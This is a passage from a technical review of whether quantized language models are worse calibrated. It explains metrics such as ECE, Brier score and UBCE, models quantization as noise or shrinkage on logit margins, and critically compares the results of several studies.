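In this formula, acc(r, k) is how often option k is the correct answer in range r, and conf(r, k) is its average probability there. With R = 2, the four questions with the lowest probabilities of "yes" have an average of 0.35, and "yes" is correct for none of them. The four with the highest have an average of 0.85, and "yes" is correct for 75% of them. The gaps are 0.35 and 0.10. "No" has the same two gaps because its probability is 1 minus that of "yes", so ACE is 0.225. ACE is larger than ECE because the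 model gives "yes" an average probability of 0.60, although "yes" is correct for only three of the eight questions.

If the options are the letters A to D, ACE can similarly reflect a model's preference for one letter. With many options, most probabilities are close to zero and can dominate the average, so Nixon and colleagues suggest excluding those below a small threshold such as 0.01. Scores published under the same name may also use different formulas. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) found that widely used code for static calibration error, the equal-width counterpart of ACE, does not follow the published definition.

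The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence c and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1 / n) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

The Brier score for the eight answers is 0.181, and the two wrong answers contribute three quarters of that. Lower is better, but *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) explains that even true probabilities rarely score 0. If an event has a true probability of 0.1, a forecast of 0.1 has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09.

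In their study of quantized models, Zhong and colleagues proposed the "upper bound calibration error" (UBCE):

UBCE = P(wrong) × average confidence when wrong + P(right) × (1 − average confidence when right)

In the example, this is 0.25 × 0.725 + 0.75 × 0.208, or 0.338. The formula equals the average absolute distance between c and y. Zhong and colleagues prove that UBCE is never smaller than the Brier score or ECE, hence its name.

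### Bins and sample size

ECE depends heavily on the bins. For the eight answers, it is 0.025 with M = 2, 0.125 with M = 4 and 0.238 with M = 8. With M = 2, all the answers fall in one bin, and most of the overconfidence cancels against the underconfidence. If every answer had its own bin, accuracy in each bin would be 0 or 1, so ECE would equal UBCE, which is 0.338.

Equal-width bins work particularly badly when most answers have similar confidence. The models that Proskurina and colleagues tested on HellaSwag had an average confidence of about 96%, so most answers would land in the top one or two of 15 bins. Bins that each hold the same number of answers spread them out.

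Even a perfectly calibrated model will usually show some measured calibration error in a small sample. If 20 answers each have a confidence of 0.70 and a 70% chance of being right, the share that are right will differ from 0.70 by about 0.08 on average, by chance alone. A test of 200 such answers in ten bins of 20 would therefore give an ECE of about 0.08. With 2,000 answers per bin, the ECE would be about 0.008.

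Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias by simulating image classifier outputs, which let them compare estimates with a known true error. In one simulation, they needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a calibration error of 2%. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave less biased estimates than the usual 15 bins of equal width.

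The bias doesn't cancel when researchers compare a quantized model with its original, because it is larger for better-calibrated models. Suppose quantization lowers the true accuracy of the answers above to 65% while their confidence stays at 0.70. The true calibration error rises from 0 to 0.05, but with 20 answers per bin the measured ECE rises on average only from about 0.08 to 0.09, so researchers using a small test can miss most of the increase.

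*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that the best number of bins for estimating calibration error grows with the cube root of the number of answers. The bound on the total bias shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes eight times as many answers. *V-ECE* (2026) instead estimates the error with a fitted recalibration function. To measure the average absolute gap, the function only needs to identify whether the true frequency is above or below the stated confidence.

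Comparisons should at least use the same questions and binning rule for both models. Resampling the questions shows how much the difference varies by chance, but Roelofs and colleagues note that it doesn't reveal the bias.

### When the metrics disagree

Suppose model A always states a confidence of 0.70 and model B always states 1.0. Both are right 70% of the time.

| Metric | Model A | Model B |
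|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| UBCE | 0.42 | 0.30 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated and model B is overconfident, yet UBCE is lower for model B. At an accuracy of 70%, a constant confidence c gives

Brier = 0.7 × (1 − c)² + 0.3 × c² = 0.21 + (c − 0.7)²

UBCE = 0.7 × (1 − c) + 0.3 × c = 0.7 − 0.4c

The Brier score is lowest when c is 0.7, but UBCE keeps falling until c reaches 1. Raising confidence lowers UBCE whenever accuracy is above one half, and reducing confidence lowers it whenever accuracy is below one half.

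A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper, and the logarithmic score would give model B an infinite penalty for being wrong at a confidence of 1.0. UBCE is an absolute loss, and *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) notes that such a loss targets the median. For a result that can only be 0 or 1, the median is the more common result.

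Zhong and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated model as one whose confidence approaches 1 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones. This is stricter than the definition of Guo and colleagues because it also requires the model's confidence to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Model A is perfectly calibrated by Guo and colleagues' definition, even though its confidence is 0.70 on both right and wrong answers.

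A rise in UBCE after quantization doesn't necessarily mean calibration got worse. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and quantization lowers its confidence from 0.80 to 0.75. ECE improves from 0.10 to 0.05 and the Brier score from 0.220 to 0.213, but UBCE rises from 0.38 to 0.40. This can happen because UBCE is an upper bound, and an upper bound can rise while the quantity it bounds falls. The two averages in UBCE are still useful separately because they show whether confidence changed on right answers, wrong answers or both.

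A rise in the Brier score shows that the probabilities predict the results less well, but worse calibration may not be the cause. Suppose a model states 0.95 on half its answers and 0.45 on the other half, and is right 95% and 45% of the time, respectively. Its accuracy is 70%, its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.148. If quantization turned it into model A, accuracy and ECE would stay the same, but the Brier score would rise to 0.21 because the model would have lost its ability to separate likely right answers from likely wrong ones, which AUROC measures.

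ECE is more specific to calibration. If the sample is large enough, a rise in ECE shows that the gap between confidence and accuracy within the bins has grown. It doesn't show whether the model became overconfident or underconfident, or whether confidence or accuracy changed. ECE can also stay stable when large changes cancel out within bins. ACE has the same limits, and it can also rise because of options the model never chose.

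For reference, a model that always outputs a confidence of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 and a UBCE of 0.50, whatever its accuracy.

### Noise on the margins

A simple model of quantization can suggest which way calibration should move. The illustration below uses assumed values and questions with two options. The original model is perfectly calibrated, so if its margin in favour of the first option is m, that option is correct with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). Across questions, the margins are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s = 2. Quantization adds an independent random error to each margin, with mean 0 and standard deviation t = 0.5.

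Among questions that end up with a quantized margin of m′, the average original margin is

m′ × s² / (s² + t²)

For m′ = 3, the average original margin is 3 × 4 / 4.25, or 2.82. It is below 3 because original margins slightly below 3 are more common than those slightly above, so more questions reach 3 through an upward error than a downward one.

An original margin of 2.82 corresponds to a probability of 94.4%. The original margins in this group also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Because the probability curve flattens as it approaches 1, the smaller margins lower the average probability more than the larger ones raise it. The model is therefore right 93.8% of the time, but the quantized margin of 3 corresponds to a confidence of 95.3%.

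| Quantized margin | Stated confidence | Right with noise of 0.5 | Right with noise of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 85.8% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 93.8% | 89.2% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |

Noise makes the calibrated model overconfident at every margin in the table. With noise of 0.5, the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most about two points, which would probably not show up in a test of a few hundred questions. Doubling the noise more than triples the gap.

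Felicio's measurements lend some support to the assumption of independent noise, but less so for very confident answers.

### Shrinking margins

Quantization might instead multiply every margin by the same factor k < 1. The model's answers and accuracy would not change, but its confidence would fall. With k = 0.8, a margin of 3 becomes 2.4. A model that was calibrated before quantization would then assign 91.7% confidence to answers that are right 95.3% of the time, which makes it underconfident.

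The same shrinkage can improve the calibration of a model that starts out overconfident. Suppose a model gives 0.90 confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time. A confidence of 0.90 corresponds to a margin of 2.20, and 0.80 to a margin of 1.39, so multiplying the margin by 0.63 corrects the error. A single factor corrects every confidence level only if all the margins are too large by the same proportion. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, applies such a factor on purpose.

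*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) discusses a related definition of overconfidence, in which forecasters are overconfident if moving all their forecasts towards equal probabilities would improve their score. Under this definition, whether a forecaster is overconfident can depend on the scoring rule.

Noise and shrinkage have opposite effects, and whether either one helps depends on the original model.

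| Original model | Effect of noise | Effect of shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Becomes overconfident | Becomes underconfident |
| Overconfident | Becomes more overconfident | Improves, unless the shrinkage goes too far |
| Underconfident | Improves, unless the noise is too strong | Becomes more underconfident |

The two can also occur together. Chen and colleagues measured a 12.5-degree rotation in Qwen3-32B. If the direction of that rotation were unrelated to the output weights, it would multiply the original logits by the cosine of the angle, about 0.976, and add a random part. The margins would shrink by 2.4% and become noisier.

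Such a mixture can change individual margins and switch some answers while barely changing ECE. In the example with noise of 0.5, shrinking the original margins by about 7% before adding the noise would cancel most of the overconfidence. At a quantized margin of 3, the model's confidence would be 95.3% and its accuracy 94.7%.

In theory, quantization can therefore raise or lower calibration error, depending on how much the margins shrink, how noisy they become and how well the original model was calibrated. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, for instance, Singh and Sajjad (2025) found that ACE rose for some combinations of model and task and fell for others.

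### Telling noise from shrinkage

To separate the two effects, researchers need both models' margins on the same questions. They can plot each quantized margin against the original, using the same two options for both, and fit a straight line. The slope estimates the shrinkage factor k, and the scatter around the line estimates the noise.

The line has to predict the quantized margin from the original one. If it predicts the original margin from the quantized one, noise alone produces a slope below 1. In the example with noise of 0.5 and no shrinkage, that slope would be 0.94, which would look like 6% shrinkage.

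A second useful slope compares confidence with results. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) gives the formula

logit(π) = a + b × logit(f)

where f is the stated probability, π is the recalibrated probability and logit(p) means the logarithm of p / (1 − p). When a is 0, a value of b below 1 means that the stated probabilities are too extreme, and a value above 1 means that they are too cautious. For a calibrated original, noise of 0.5 would lower b from 1 to about 0.90, and shrinkage with k = 0.8 would raise it to 1.25.

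| What to measure, starting from a calibrated model | Noise alone | Shrinkage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of quantized margins against original margins | About 1 | Below 1 |
| Scatter around that line | Present | None |
| Answers that change | Some, mostly near-ties | None |
| Accuracy | Falls | Unchanged |
| Slope b of results against confidence | Below 1 | Above 1 |

Dutta and colleagues counted answers that changed when they quantized their models. Those changes can't have come from shrinkage alone, because multiplying all the logits by one positive factor doesn't change their order, but shrinkage may have occurred alongside other changes to the logits.

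Shrinkage in logit margins is hard to detect from very uncertain answers. A 5% shrinkage reduces a margin of 5 by 0.25, but it reduces a margin of 0.5 by only 0.025, which noise can easily hide. Some shrinkage could therefore still have occurred even though Felicio found that small margins narrowed about as often as they widened. A test for shrinkage needs to include confident answers and record their logits, because rounding probabilities to 0.99 or 1.00 hides the differences between large margins.

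Average confidence is also a poor way to tell shrinkage from noise. Shrinkage always lowers it in the two-option model, but noise can move it either way. Noise raises confidence on exact ties by pushing the two options apart, and it lowers average confidence on answers that started near 0.90. Singh and Sajjad found slightly lower confidence in most of their 4-bit models, which could come from shrinkage or from noise on tests with few near-ties.

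For models trained at 4 bits with no full-precision original, researchers can measure only b.

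## Whether quantized models are worse calibrated

Quantized language models are often somewhat worse calibrated than their originals, but the effect ranges from large to negligible, and sometimes calibration improves. The clearest increases in calibration error are in certain 4-bit models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while others of the same size barely change.

Researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions. Zhong and colleagues concluded that quantized models are consistently worse calibrated, but Singh and Sajjad called the effect "generally minor". *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found slight harm among the quantized models in its benchmark of 80. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) reported that reliability peaks at 4 bits. *Quantisation Reshapes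 the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that Proskurina and colleagues also found higher calibration error in their 4-bit models. The four main studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| Study | Quantized models | Precision | How confidence was read | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen-2.5-7B | 4-bit | Probability of "yes"; stated confidence | Brier score, UBCE |
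| Singh and Sajjad | Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5 3B and 7B | 4-bit and 8-bit | Probability of a one-token answer | ACE |
| Tao and colleagues | Qwen3, mainly 0.6B to 32B | 8-bit and 4-bit | Five readings | ECE, AUROC |
| Ayadi and colleagues | Llama 3, 1B to 70B; OPT; Qwen3 | 2, 3, 4 and 8-bit | Entropy of token probabilities | AUROC, token-level Brier score |

### Higher error in 41 of 48 comparisons

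Zhong and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge, and had the models write out their answers. They prompted each model seven times per question, showing it its earlier answers each time, and pooled the answers from all the models. Every model then gave its confidence in every pooled answer. Because the original and quantized versions judged the same answers, any change in error comes from a change in confidence, not accuracy. But the pool includes other models' answers and later attempts, so the results show how well a model judges answers in general and may not show how far users can trust its own first answer.

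The table gives the percentage change in error from the original versions to the quantized ones. Zhong and colleagues made some of the quantized versions with GPTQ and bitsandbytes and downloaded others already quantized.

| Model | Change in Brier score | Change in UBCE | Comparisons with higher error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.6% to +48.3% | −0.8% to +24.7% | 14 of 16 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | −2.5% to +3.0% | −0.2% to +1.7% | 12 of 16 |
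| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.5% to +36.4% | −1.6% to +23.8% | 15 of 16 |

The total of 41 increases counts a 0.1% rise the same as a 48% rise. Fifteen of the increases are below 2%, and thirteen are above 10%, none of them in Mistral. The comparisons are also not independent, because the Brier score and UBCE use the same confidence values. Both metrics rose in 18 of the 24 sets of values, both fell in one, and one rose while the other fell in five.

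How much quantization raises the Brier score depends on the combination of quantization method and how confidence is measured. With Llama on ARC-Challenge, GPTQ raised the Brier score of stated confidence by 48%, but bitsandbytes raised it by only 3%. When the model instead judged each answer with "yes" or "no", the increase was 24% with GPTQ and 21% with bitsandbytes.

Zhong and colleagues give no confidence intervals and report these comparisons only as percentages. A 48% increase would add 0.07 to a Brier score of 0.15 but 0.14 to a score of 0.30. To see how much chance could contribute, suppose a test has 1,000 answers and a Brier score of 0.25, and the change in each answer's squared error has a standard deviation of 0.10. A 95% interval for the average change would then extend about 0.006 either way, or 2.5% of the score. Most of the changes in Mistral are no larger than this, but chance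 is unlikely to explain the increases of 15% or more in Llama.

Some of the Qwen results may reflect a difference in training. Zhong and colleagues list the instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B as the original model, but the quantized bitsandbytes copy they list comes from the version without instruction tuning. If they used that copy, eight of the 48 comparisons mix the effects of quantization and instruction tuning.

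Zhong and colleagues also tested six sizes of Qwen-2.5 on ARC-Challenge, using stated confidence and UBCE.

| Size | Original | GPTQ | bitsandbytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.666 | 0.482 | 0.603 |
| 1.5B | 0.460 | 0.473 | 0.482 |
| 3B | 0.394 | 0.408 | 0.358 |
| 7B | 0.357 | 0.441 | 0.449 |
| 14B | 0.436 | 0.443 | 0.457 |
| 32B | 0.187 | 0.184 | 0.189 |

Four of the 12 quantized versions had lower error than the original, although the paper concludes that quantization harms calibration at every size. The 0.5B original had a higher error than the 0.50 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would give, so it was probably very sure of many wrong answers, and a general drop in confidence would have reduced its error. Except at 7B, quantization never increased error by more than 5%.

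The 7B row implies increases of 24% for GPTQ and 26% for bitsandbytes, but the main comparison gives −1.6% and +0.2% with the same dataset, reading and metric. Unless one set of figures is a mistake, repeating the measurement changed the result by more than most of the effects in the study.

### What peaks at 4 bits

The peak that Ayadi and colleagues report concerns the best use of a fixed amount of memory, so it is not the opposite result it appears to be. They compared models by total bits, the number of parameters multiplied by the bits per weight. Qwen3-32B at 4 bits is therefore compared with Qwen3-8B at 16 bits, since each takes up about 15.3 GB. If the 32B model does better, 4 bits is a good choice for that amount of memory, even if rounding has made the model worse than the unquantized original.

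The claim also rests mainly on ranking quality. For each answer, Ayadi and colleagues calculated the entropy of the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary at every token and took the average. They then calculated AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, so halving every confidence value would make a well-calibrated model underconfident without changing its AUROC.

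Their results for the full-precision Llama models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, already rise and fall with size.

| Model at 16 bits | Accuracy | AUROC of entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.8% | 0.683 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.9% | 0.722 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.1% | 0.715 |
| Llama-3-70B | 72.8% | 0.503 |

The 70B model was the most accurate, but its entropy separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Quantization can't be the reason, because these results are from the unquantized models. The advantage of "moderately sized" models in the study therefore comes at least partly from the largest model's weakness.

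Ayadi and colleagues also used a Brier score, but a different one from Zhong and colleagues. It compares the model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary with the next token of the reference answer. If that token has a probability of 0.60 and two others have 0.30 and 0.10, the score is 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.10², or 0.26. This measures how well the model predicts the wording of the reference answer, so a model that prefers another correct wording can score badly. The score doesn't compare the model's confidence in a whole answer with how often such answers are right.

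The graphs also favour quantization because they show only the best-performing method for each bit width, while the 16-bit original has only one result. They leave out QuaRot and Quanto because other methods did better. Ayadi and colleagues tested 1,000 questions per dataset, which gives an AUROC near 0.72 a standard error of roughly 0.016. If five 4-bit versions were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the best version's AUROC would appear about 0.019 too high. The actual bias is probably smaller because all the versions answered the same questions.

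The curves are uncertain too. Ayadi and colleagues fitted this formula separately for each bit width, where B is the number of total bits:

metric = a × (log B)² + b × log B + c

The formula has three coefficients, and the Llama family supplies at most four model sizes for each curve. Unless a is zero, the formula has a peak or a trough, although it may lie outside the range of the tested models.

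Ayadi and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing 4-bit models with their originals. The GPTQ, AWQ and HQQ (another post-training quantization method) versions of Llama-3-8B had higher AUROC than the original on questions with typos, slang and similar changes. An appendix extends the comparison to other model sizes and families, and the researchers write that 4-bit models "often match or outperform" the originals on calibration and uncertainty. Their graphs, which lack confidence intervals, suggest that 4-bit quantization need not harm these measures but don't establish that it improves them.

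The favourable results don't extend to 2 bits, where the token probabilities moved far from the original models' and performance was consistently poor. At 3 bits, the probabilities shifted more than at 4 bits, but the shift shrank as model size increased from 1 to 8 billion parameters.

### Small changes in both directions

Singh and Sajjad compared each model with its quantized versions on five tasks, including yes-or-no questions, toxic comments and film reviews. Most tests had thousands of examples. They limited each answer to a single token and used that token's probability as the measure of confidence.

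Whether ACE rose or fell depended on the model. At 4 bits, it rose on some tasks and fell on others for Llama-2-7B, stayed similar or fell for Phi-2, and tended to fall for Mistral-7B. For both Qwen models, it stayed the same or rose. At 8 bits, Llama-2-7B was consistently better calibrated than the original model, while Phi-2's calibration changed erratically.

Phi-2's accuracy on film reviews also fell 17% at 8 bits. Since 8-bit rounding is finer than 4-bit rounding, the cause may be the particular 8-bit method or its software.

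Some large drops in confidence hardly affected calibration. On toxic comments, 4-bit quantization lowered Llama-2-7B's average confidence by 13% and its accuracy by 14%, so the gap between them hardly changed. Singh and Sajjad show ACE only in bar charts, so the size of the smaller changes is hard to judge.

Tao and colleagues published exact figures from tests on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult exam questions. They asked each model for a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. For each response, they recorded the stated confidence, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and a score that a second language model assigned for hedging words such as "probably". For some models they also drew ten more responses and measured agreement with the first answer or the share of the most common answer.

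The table gives the change in ECE after quantization, calculated from their results. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format, and the AWQ versions have 4-bit weights.

| Qwen3 model | Token probability | Stated number | Hedging words | Agreement | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, FP8 | +0.004 | −0.028 | +0.013 | −0.023 | −0.003 |
| 1.7B, FP8 | +0.001 | −0.027 | +0.004 | −0.022 | −0.005 |
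| 4B, FP8 | −0.001 | −0.002 | +0.001 | −0.015 | −0.010 |
| 8B, FP8 | −0.002 | +0.003 | +0.002 | −0.018 | −0.014 |
| 14B, FP8 | −0.001 | +0.003 | −0.002 | −0.006 | −0.004 |
| 14B, AWQ | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.002 | – | – |
| 32B, AWQ | −0.014 | +0.004 | −0.001 | – | – |

Tao and colleagues concluded that quantization slightly degrades confidence estimates, but these figures don't show consistent harm to calibration. For the three confidence measures that need only one response, ECE rose in 12 cases and fell in nine, mostly by less than 0.01. For the two that need repeated samples, ECE fell in all ten cases. The original models' ECE under token probability ranged from 0.579 at 0.6B to 0.149 at 32B, so model size affected ECE far more than quantization did.

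The improvement under repeated sampling is hard to explain. The FP8 versions must have given the same answer slightly less often, which would improve calibration because the originals were overconfident. But their token probabilities and accuracy hardly changed, so rounding may not be the cause. A difference in sampling settings or in the software that ran the models could have produced the same improvement.

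### When training matters more than rounding

*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) tested quantization on ten models that classify images by matching them with text descriptions but don't generate text. ECE fell in nearly 40% of about 20,000 test runs with 8-bit weights and activations, and both accuracy and calibration improved in 8.5%. Models trained on curated data often became better calibrated, but those trained on LAION, a large and noisy collection from the web, had 49% higher ECE on average.

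Bouguerra and colleagues attribute the improvements to noise that reduces overconfidence. Their plots suggest a different explanation, because the models trained on the curated WIT dataset started out underconfident and the LAION models overconfident. Noise on the margins would make both groups more confident, which would improve calibration in the WIT models and worsen it in the LAION models. The quantization method also mattered. Quantizing the text encoder after training nearly doubled calibration error, while methods that included further training lowered it by 5% overall.

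Training can produce a much larger difference in calibration than rounding does. Sharma, at University Hospitals of Leicester, compared two quantized systems based on Gemma-2-2B. The first, an instruction-tuned model quantized after training, had an ECE of 0.293. The second used QLoRA, which keeps the main weights at low precision and trains a small set of additional weights. Its ECE was 0.038, although the first system was 23% more accurate.

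This doesn't show that QLoRA protects a model from the effects of quantization, because, as Sharma acknowledges, the two systems also differed in how much instruction tuning they had received. The type of training may also matter. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning produces well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which train a model towards rewarded or preferred answers, make it overconfident. If the instruction-tuned Gemma was trained with reinforcement learning or DPO, it could have been overconfident before quantization. Isolating the effect of rounding would require comparing each system with its 16-bit version.

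### Newer and reasoning models

The comparisons above mostly use models that answer directly or after a short explanation. Many current models write long chains of reasoning first, and an early rounding error could change the whole chain. Tao and colleagues include one large quantized reasoning model, Qwen3-235B in FP8. Without extended reasoning, its ECE was about 0.19 for all three measures of confidence taken from a single response. With reasoning, it was 0.048 for token probability, 0.025 for the stated number and 0.015 for hedging words.

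An 8-bit model can thus be well calibrated, but Tao and colleagues don't list the 16-bit version, so the effect of quantization is unknown. The figures may also be too favourable, because Tao and colleagues dropped responses from which they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence. These made up 17% of responses on average and included reasoning that ran past the length limit. The model's accuracy with reasoning is 88% in their tables but 67% in the text, and the dropped responses might explain the difference.

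Reasoning can also make one measure of confidence better calibrated and another worse. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compares vision-language models with and without reasoning. In most settings, reasoning made the highest token probability less well calibrated. For one model on visual mathematics problems, its ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But agreement among samples became better calibrated in all 16 comparisons. A test of quantized reasoning models that used only one of these measures could therefore start from an unusually good or bad baseline.

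Recent work doesn't settle the general direction either. *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that quantization affects both accuracy and reliability, and that methods guided by sample data can reduce these effects. *Precision-Induced Miscalibration*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, describes quantized neural networks that still give the right answer but become overconfident, and attributes the overconfidence to the hardware's arithmetic. By contrast, confidence fell slightly in most of Singh and Sajjad's 4-bit models.

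### Why the results differ

Precision explains part of the disagreement. Most of the near-zero changes in Tao and colleagues' results come from 8-bit models, and Zhong and colleagues tested only 4-bit ones. But it can't explain why 4-bit quantization affected Mistral and Llama so differently in the same study, or why Singh and Sajjad found that the same method had opposite effects on different models.

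Whether quantization worsens calibration probably depends on whether the original model was overconfident or underconfident, which varies with the questions as well as the model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that overconfidence varied by question set and increased with difficulty. A quantized model could therefore look better calibrated than its original on a hard exam and worse on an easy one, even if its confidence fell by the same amount on both.

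The studies also differ in whether accuracy could change. Zhong and colleagues held the answers fixed, but the models in the other studies gave their own. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the effects of confidence and accuracy can be separated for the 4-bit Qwen3 models.

| Token-probability reading | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
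|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 0.632 | 0.292 | 0.924 |
| Qwen3-14B, AWQ | 0.615 | 0.319 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 0.697 | 0.149 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3-32B, AWQ | 0.711 | 0.135 | 0.846 |

On this assumption, 0.017 of the 0.027 increase for the 14B model came from lower accuracy and 0.010 from higher confidence. The whole improvement for the 32B model came from higher accuracy. But quantization may not have caused these accuracy changes, because Tao and colleagues dropped unusable responses separately for each model, so the two versions may have been scored on different questions.

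Zhong and colleagues' results for Llama show that measured calibration also depends on the metric and on how confidence is read from the model. These choices matter outside quantization too. *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (2024) found that the change in ECE after alignment tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and preferences, varied considerably with the choice of metric.

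The evidence for harm is strongest for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhong and colleagues held the answers fixed, and many of the increases are so large that they are unlikely to be due to chance. Their claim that quantized models are consistently worse calibrated has much weaker support, because Mistral barely changed and some sizes of Qwen improved. The peak Ayadi and colleagues found doesn't contradict the Llama results, because it comes mainly from comparing how different models rank their answers within a given amount of memory.

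### A more decisive comparison

To isolate the effect of quantization, researchers should quantize one known checkpoint themselves and run both versions with the same software, prompts and sampling settings. For GPTQ and AWQ, they should repeat the quantization with several quantization samples to see whether the result depends on the sample. They should also choose the methods and metrics in advance, because reporting only the best 4-bit version makes quantization look better than it is.

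One way to test whether quantization worsens calibration would be to have the original and quantized models judge the same fixed answers, which isolates the change in confidence. Another would be to have each model judge its own answers, which is closer to what users experience. Both tests should measure confidence in more than one way and include models and question sets for which the original model is overconfident, underconfident and nearly calibrated.

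Researchers should pair the results question by question and keep unusable responses in the count. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) uses such pairing in tests of quantized models that handle images and text. It compared two ways of quantizing a model and found an accuracy difference of 0.005 (95% interval −0.010 to 0.020), so either could be more accurate. Similar intervals for ECE and the Brier score would show which small changes deserve attention.

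Pairing also reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose 10% of answers change between right and wrong, these changes nearly cancel out, and confidence is almost constant. Measuring the change in average overconfidence to within 0.01 with 95% confidence would then take about 3,800 questions if both versions answered the same ones. With separate sets of questions and an accuracy of 70%, it would take about 16,000 for each version.

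Researchers should run the original model at least twice under the same conditions as the quantized one. If two runs of the original differ as much as the original and quantized models do, the difference between the models is not evidence that quantization had an effect.

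## Whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones

In the few models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that researchers have compared directly, quantization to 4 or 5 bits seems to do little harm to how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. At 3 bits the separation can get much worse, and in one far smaller model it almost disappeared at 4 bits.

### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

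The usual measure of ranking quality is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The formula in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares every right answer i with every wrong answer j:

AUROC = (1 / (N_right × N_wrong)) × Σ_i Σ_j [c_i > c_j]

The bracket is 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence c, and 0 if it doesn't. Ties usually count as one half. The table gives six invented answers to two-option questions, with their confidence before and after two kinds of change.

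| Answer | Result | Original confidence | Margin halved | Margin moved up or down by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 2 | right | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 4 | right | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 5 | right | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

Pairing each of the four right answers with each of the two wrong ones gives eight pairs. In the original column, the right answer has the higher confidence in six of them, so AUROC is 0.75. In the other two pairs, right answers 4 and 5 have lower confidence than wrong answer 3.

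*Generating with Confidence* (2023) notes that an AUROC value is hard to interpret. A risk-coverage curve is closer to what a user experiences. It assumes that the model answers only the questions it is most confident about. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the example, as the model goes from answering one question to six, the risk is 0, 0, 0.33, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.33. The average of these values, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), is 0.19. Ranking the answers perfectly by confidence would give 0.09, and ranking them randomly would give 0.33 on average.

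### How calibration and ranking can part

Halving every margin lowers the average confidence in the example from 0.73 to 0.64 but leaves the order unchanged, so AUROC stays at 0.75 and the risk-coverage curve stays the same. Calibration changes because confidence falls while accuracy remains 0.67. In the last column, three margins rise by 0.3 and three fall by the same amount. Average confidence hardly changes, but answer 6 moves above answer 5 in the ranking, and AUROC falls to 0.63.

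Small amounts of noise usually do little damage. Suppose the confidence scores of right answers and of wrong answers each follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and that their averages are a distance D apart. If quantization adds independent noise with standard deviation t and no answers change, then

AUROC = Φ( D / √(2(s² + t²)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With D and s both equal to 1, AUROC is 0.76 without noise. It falls to 0.75 with noise of 0.25, to 0.74 with noise of 0.5 and to 0.69 with noise of 1.0. Noise has to be nearly as large as the natural spread of the scores before the loss is easy to see.

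When questions have more than two options, multiplying all the logits by one factor can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 to two options on one question and almost nothing to the other two, while on another question it assigns 0.78 to one option and 0.073 to each of the other three. Halving the logits lowers the top probabilities to 0.55 and 0.52, so the second answer now ranks below the first.

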